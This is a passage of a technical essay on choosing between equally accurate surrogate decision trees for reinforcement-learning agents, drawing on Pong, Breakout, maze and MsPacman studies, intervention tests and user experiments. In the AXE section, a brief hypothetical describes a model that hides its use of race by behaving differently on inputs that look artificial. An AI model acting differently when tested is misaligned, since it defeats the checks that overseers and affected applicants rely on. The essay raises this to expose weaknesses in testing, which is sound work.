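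They then let a random player run for 100,000 frames and measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. If the ball's height is spread evenly over about 156 pixels, we estimate that the opponent's paddle, which is 16 pixels tall, is typically within about 4 pixels of the height predicted from the ball's. Ordinary play therefore contains few states in which a tree that follows the ball and a tree that follows the opponent would act very differently.

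To test what the players depended on, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. In the ordinary game, the tree-based players had averaged 17.2 points, and separate deep agents, which take the screen image as input, had averaged 16.4. With the opponent hidden, both fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the ordinary game. Attribution maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they had not indicated that hiding the opponent would cause this drop.

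The opponent's position is not necessary for playing well. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, the new agents averaged 17.5 points and could also cope with an invisible opponent. But because these are new agents, the result doesn't show whether the original agent used the opponent's position.

Hiding the opponent also makes every frame look unfamiliar, so even an agent that followed the ball might fail just because the opponent was missing. A version of the game called LazyEnemy reduces this problem by keeping everything visible and breaking only the link between the opponent and the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) create this version by editing the console's memory while the game runs, because the source code is not public. Whenever the ball is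 moving towards the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still.

The tests covered six kinds of deep agent trained only on the ordinary game. The scores are averages over the middle half of the episodes.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
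| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents go from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score drops only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. An engineer therefore can't assume that an explanation of one Pong agent applies to another. A tree that follows the opponent may explain the DQN agent well but IMPALA poorly.

The altered game is not harder for people. Blüml and colleagues recruited more than 120 volunteers, let each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, and then tested them on the ordinary game and an altered version. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong.

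These results are strong evidence that five of the agents depend on how the opponent moves, but they don't show that those agents ignore the ball. An agent that combined the two heights, as the braking agent combines its two sensors, would also fail when the opponent stood still. The engineer could settle this by testing the agent in the disagreement states. Suppose the agent's paddle is at a height of 90, the ball is at 120 and the opponent has stopped at 60. A tree that follows the ball moves the paddle up, and one that follows the opponent moves it down. If the agent moved down in nearly all such states, wherever the ball was, the engineer could conclude that it follows the opponent.

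### Two Pong trees with the same score

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, provide an actual pair of trees. They fitted a small oblique tree to a Pong agent and converted it into a short computer program. One of its six tests used the opponent's height, which they replaced with the ball's height, changing nothing else. The original and edited trees performed equally well in the ordinary game, but only the original's performance dropped in the LazyEnemy variant.

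One change to the environment distinguished two trees that ordinary scores could not. The edited tree plays better, but it is probably the worse explanation. If the agent behind the trees also fails when the opponent stands still, as the PPO agent in the table does, a good surrogate should fail there too. An engineer should keep the edited tree to replace the agent, but the original to understand why the agent fails.

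The 2024 study compares scores, which don't show how often each tree took the same action as the agent in LazyEnemy. Two players can both lose 21 to 3 while moving in different directions most of the time. To choose between the trees as explanations, the engineer would have to compare each tree's actions with the agent's.

### How to weigh rival explanations

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an experiment that shows why observation alone can fail and how to choose a useful intervention. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same time. One is the leader, which picks a direction at random, and the other is an imitator, which matches the leader except that it moves at random 10% of the time.

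The two agents go the same way 95% of the time whichever one leads, because half of the random moves match by chance. Every sequence of moves is as likely with a blue leader as with a red one, so no recording can show which agent leads.

Now suppose an experimenter forces the red agent to step left. If red leads, blue also goes left with probability 0.95. If blue leads, the probability is only 0.5. Starting from even odds, after five forced moves that blue matches, the probability that red leads is

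$$\frac{0.95^5}{0.95^5 + 0.5^5} \approx 0.96.$$

A single mismatch would cut the odds on red by a factor of ten.

The paper concludes from the experiment that the analyst has to propose rival causal explanations, then choose manipulations that make the observations more likely under one than under another. For surrogates, the trees are the rival explanations, and the states where they disagree serve as the manipulations.

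However, the calculation compares only the explanations on the list, and it can strongly favour a wrong one. Suppose the engineer assumes that a correct tree matches the braking agent in 90% of disagreement states, and queries 12 states in which only the radar is below 5. If tree 2 matches in 10 of them and tree 1 in 2, as we would expect from an even sample, the odds in favour of tree 2 are $9^8$ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. Yet tree 2 is wrong about the agent. If the list also included the rule "brake when the sum is below 10", that rule would match all 12 answers and beat tree 2 by 81 to 1. The share of matches therefore matters as well as the odds, and two mismatches in 12 are a sign that tree 2 is missing something.

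### Two checks from supervised learning

Software testers often don't know a program's correct output, but they may know how two outputs should be related. *Metamorphic testing* checks such relations. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, apply it to explanations of ordinary prediction models. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine models with an error within 15% of the best.

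They explained each model's predictions with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear surrogate around one input. Then they changed the features and counted how often each of five expected relations failed:

| Expected relation | Houses: SHAP, LIME | Wine: SHAP, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6%, 6% | 26%, 20% |
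| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1%, 2% | 14%, 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76%, 72% | 66%, too few cases |
| Changing a feature with almost no importance has almost no effect | 33%, 30% | 28%, 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51%, 33% | 70%, 69% |

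The third relation bears most directly on uniqueness. When two equally good models had different explanations, the models usually did not differ in the way the explanations implied. The researchers suggest that many of the differences come from the explanation method rather than the models. Pairs of models disagreed about the top feature at most 12% of the time, so such cases were uncommon. The researchers also caution that a failed relation does not always mean the explanation is wrong, since features can interact.

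These tests concern many models with one explanation each, and an engineer would have to adapt them to compare many possible trees for one agent. A small change to a feature often leaves the agent's action the same, so measuring the change in its action probabilities or Q-values would be better. The size of each feature change would also have to suit the environment, because using the same amount for every feature may produce states that can't occur.

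The fourth relation is the most useful one to adapt. For a tree, it becomes "changing a feature that the tree never tests should not change the agent's action". Both trees in the braking example fail this because each omits a sensor that the agent uses. The adapted relation can detect such omissions, whereas the test by Sieusahai and Guzdial can't because it changes only the features that a surrogate relies on.

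AXE, the other check, scores feature-importance explanations without needing a known correct answer or relying on how sensitive the model is to changes in its input. It is designed to detect a deception in which someone picks, from several models with identical predictions, one that the usual methods explain falsely. A lender could do this to hide that its model uses race. AXE detected the deception every time in its developers' reported tests.

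AXE scores lists of features, so an engineer would first have to convert each tree into such a list. Permutation importance is one way to do this, and it gives the same result for predictively equivalent trees.

The deception also points to a weakness of intervention tests. A model could use race for every real applicant but switch to income whenever the input looks artificial. A tester who changed one feature at a time might produce only artificial-looking inputs and never discover that the model uses race. A network could behave this way without anyone intending it, because its training doesn't determine what it does with inputs that never occur.

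### Impossible states and features that move together

Engelhardt and colleagues' mountain car network accelerates to the right in a region that no episode enters. If two surrogates differ only there, the network's action shows which one matches the network better, but not how the car normally drives. The engineer should therefore report a separate score for each group of states from the procedure. If a tree matches the agent in 95% of the disagreement states that a sensor fault could produce and in 40% of the impossible ones, a safety reviewer should rely on the 95%.

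It can also be hard to tell whether an agent failed because it relied on the altered feature or because the altered scene was unfamiliar. In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the protective shields sideways by three pixels, a change that players may not notice. The DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 475. This drop does not by itself show that the exact position of the shields is the reason for most of the agent's actions.

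A useful control is a change that looks just as odd but should not matter under either tree. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out blocks, provides one. The PPO agent scored 391 in the ordinary game, 413 when the researchers coloured all the blocks red, and 4 when they coloured the ball and paddle red instead. Red objects alone evidently don't confuse this agent, so the collapse is specific to changing the ball and paddle.

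Comparing surrogate trees that test only positions and speeds would not reveal the Breakout failure, however many the engineer fitted. These trees receive the same inputs whatever the colours are, so each one gives the same actions in all three versions.

Some correlated features are easier to separate than others. In cart-pole, an engineer can break the link between position and velocity without creating an impossible state by starting the cart at rest far from the centre of the track. In Pong, the engineer has to edit the game's memory to separate the ball from the opponent. To separate the radar from the camera, the engineer has to supply a false reading, although a real fault could produce the same reading.

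Some features can't be changed independently. In the pendulum problem, for instance, the sine and cosine of the angle have to change together. Two trees that disagree only on impossible pairs of values take the same action in every possible state. The engineer can treat them as equivalent and report that the agent uses the angle, without trying to decide between sine and cosine.

The length of the intervention matters too. LazyEnemy changes the game for a whole episode, so one poor move can leave the agent in a position it can't recover from, and the final score depends on both how much the agent relies on the opponent and how well it recovers. Querying the agent in a single state isolates one decision, but doesn't show whether that decision matters for the result. If the agent has a memory, its action also depends on what it saw earlier, so the engineer has to supply a whole history that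 fits the altered state. Two histories that end in the same state may produce different actions.

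## Studies of people given different explanations of the same policy

An engineer can use intervention tests to find which of two trees matches the agent better, but the person who has to approve the agent usually sees only one tree. If people reached the same decision whichever tree they saw, it would matter little that other trees fit equally well. Testing this would require giving different people different, equally faithful trees of the same agent, and nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest experiments vary the form of an explanation or show people conflicting explanations of an ordinary classifier.

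### Two accurate trees of one policy

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two kinds of tree that explain the same policy. The policy moves a player called Bob through a maze on a 20-by-20 grid. A *complete* tree gives Bob's action at every leaf. A *contrastive* tree gives his action only where it differs from that of a second player, Alice, and marks the other leaves "same as Alice". Participants first memorised Alice's rule, which was to move up if the vertical position was below 10, move down otherwise, and stay put if something blocked the way.

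Either the contrastive tree or the complete tree can be smaller. If Bob moves right in the left third of the maze and copies Alice everywhere else, the contrastive tree needs only one test, while the complete tree also has to include Alice's rule. If Bob always moves up, the complete tree is a single leaf, but the contrastive tree has to separate the states where Alice moves up from those where she moves down.

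The researchers used only trees that matched the policy in at least 99% of test states. Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and large ones 9 or 10. Each participant predicted Bob's action in eight marked squares, four with each kind of tree. The researchers recruited 87 people but excluded 36 who got practice questions wrong on the second attempt, so the results come from people who can read a tree fairly comfortably.

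| Tree sizes | Correct, complete tree | Correct, contrastive tree | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | neither | complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | neither | neither |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | complete | neither |

The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may take extra effort. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but the samples were small, and the gap between 83% and 72% was about five people.

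The two trees express practically the same rule, so anyone who reads them correctly gives the same answer with either. The experiment therefore shows that the form of an accurate tree affects how quickly and easily people use it, though the policies were randomly generated rules rather than trained agents. An engineer with several trees that predict the same actions can reasonably choose the one that people read best. If the trees predict different actions, ease of reading is not a good basis for choosing, because the easier tree may be the wrong one.

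### Preference and understanding

The best form of explanation also depends on the reader. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, converted one decision tree for a simulated car on a highway into a short program and two versions of a text, one of them simplified. They gave each of 231 participants one of the four explanations and asked them to predict the car's actions. Participants predicted better with the tree than with the texts, but rated the texts as more usable. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people with little computer science experience instead predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree.

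Preferences can also change with the situation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios and full explanations in two others.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason not to rely on preferences. The researchers trained four deep agents to play MsPacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They explained each agent's decisions in four ways and asked 100 participants to identify the agent's goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

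| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People drew different conclusions about the same agents when given different explanations. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified the goal about half as often with the description. When they were "very confident" using the description, they were right 20.8% of the time.

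None of these explanations is a surrogate tree, and they contain different information, so unequal accuracy is not surprising. But the ratings show that people's belief that they understand the agent is poor evidence that they do, so a study of trees has to test what people can predict.

### When people see the explanations conflict

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence on what practitioners do with conflicting explanations. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use feature attributions to explain models. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-one considered two explanations to disagree if their top features were different, and 18 if the top features were in a different order. Many would therefore probably think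 that two predictively equivalent cart-pole trees conflict, because the trees test the features in a different order.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of attributions for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers then asked participants which explanation they would rely on and why. The most common reasons were that one method was newer or had a better theory behind it (33%) and that one explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%).

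The survey also asked how people resolve such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had experienced them, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The often-quoted figure of 86% who choose arbitrarily or don't know what to do therefore represents 12 people. Nobody appears to have repeated the study, and *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations, still cites the 2022 interviews as evidence that disagreement is common in practice.

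These findings carry over only partly to surrogate trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many attribution methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Two surrogate trees, however, both predict which action the agent takes in a given state. When their predictions differ, at least one is wrong, and the engineer can query the agent to find out which. Two of the practitioners suggested comparing fidelity, but this doesn't help when both trees have the same fidelity.

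People probably also rely on intuition when choosing between surrogate trees. Someone who expects a vehicle to brake based on radar may choose the radar tree for that reason alone. Similarly, the language models that judged readability for ComTree may have favoured the features developers expect.

Conflicting explanations can also make people wrongly lose trust in the models being explained. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes interviews with 15 education experts about two models that predict which students are struggling. The experts learned that both models had the same design and an accuracy of 96.65%. The models agreed on their predictions for two students, but their reasons differed slightly for the first student and completely for the second. The experts' trust in the models dropped considerably when the reasons were completely different.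 When two human teaching assistants disagreed in the same way, trust in them did not fall.

Models of the same design can easily agree on a prediction but not on the reasons for it, which three of the experts could not imagine. When the researchers retrained such a model with different random seeds, the time students spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one model and 0 in another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of classifier on 20 datasets. When two classifiers made the same prediction, their explanations differed in at least one of the top three features in 76.8% of cases.

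The experts were judging two models, whereas two surrogate trees describe one agent. If the trees conflict, a reviewer should trust them less as explanations but has no new reason to think the agent performs badly.

Showing people a conflict in AI advice may not change their decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that combined an assessment based on an image with another based on listed attributes. They followed the advice more when they saw the two assessments agree, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. In contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people agreed with a language model's wrong answers less often when its explanations were inconsistent.

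If an engineer shows a reviewer several trees from one fitting run, the trees' agreement might make the reviewer more confident even though it is weak evidence.

### What a test with one tree can show

*ReShap* tested people on an actual surrogate of a deep agent. Fifty participants saw states from MsPacman with one decision tree and answered four questions about which action the tree would choose. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper presents accuracy, response times and trust only as charts.

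An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, even if the agent would have acted differently. A participant could therefore score 100% by comparing numbers with thresholds and still be wrong about the agent wherever the tree was wrong. The features also had no names or meanings, so participants could follow the tree correctly without any idea of how the agent plays.

It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree the paper says they are based on first tests feature 13. The values are on the same scale as the root threshold of the SILVER tree for MsPacman, so the questions may come from a similar tree.

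Even with clear results, the study could not show whether non-uniqueness matters, because every participant saw the same tree. Participants might have trusted another tree with the same fidelity just as much but made different predictions from it. A surrogate with high fidelity can give users a false impression of the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani examined this risk with domain experts in a 2020 study cited by Krishna and colleagues. *ReShap* leaves comparisons between different kinds of surrogate to future work.

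### The missing study

A study of non-uniqueness would keep the agent fixed and vary the tree between participants:

1. Choose an agent that the researchers can query in any state, and several trees of similar size with nearly equal fidelity. Use the leaf test to confirm that the trees are not equivalent.
2. Assign each participant at random to one tree. Give another group a rearranged but equivalent version of one of the trees, and a third group two conflicting trees with the disagreement states marked. A control group sees only recordings of the agent.
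3. Ask everyone to predict the agent's action in states where the trees agree, in visited disagreement states, and in disagreement states that a fault could produce.
4. Ask which features the agent uses, and ask for a decision, such as whether to approve the agent for use with a sensor that sometimes fails.
5. Score the predictions against the agent's actions, and compare the decisions between groups.

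The group with the rearranged tree makes it possible to separate the effect of a tree's shape from the effect of its actions. If this group makes the same decisions as the group with the original tree, but people with non-equivalent trees decide differently, the difference comes from the actions the trees predict. The group with two trees would show whether people can use a conflict between them.

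In the braking example, people given the radar tree would wrongly expect the vehicle to brake when the camera is stuck at a high reading, and might approve a dangerous vehicle. A stuck radar would mislead people given the camera tree instead. The study should therefore include both faults, or one tree will look better just because of the fault the researchers chose.

The researchers also have to select disagreement states deliberately. The radar and camera trees disagree in 4% of visited states. If a study asked four questions, as the *ReShap* study did, and drew them at random from the visited states, the chance of including no disagreement state would be $0.96^4$, or about 85%. Participants would then do equally well with either tree, and the study would wrongly suggest that the choice of tree makes no difference.

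The study also needs enough participants to detect a difference in approval. If 60% of people given one tree approve the vehicle and 40% of people given another do, the researchers need nearly 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the same proportion of people failed the practice questions as in the maze experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 170 per group.

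An engineer can run a small version of this study before a safety review. Two reviewers each receive a different tree from the near-equal set and write down their predictions and decision without consulting each other. If they disagree, the cause may be the reviewers rather than the trees, so each reviewer looks at the other's tree and says whether it changes their decision. If either decision changes, the engineer should query the agent in the states where the trees predict different actions before anyone approves the agent.
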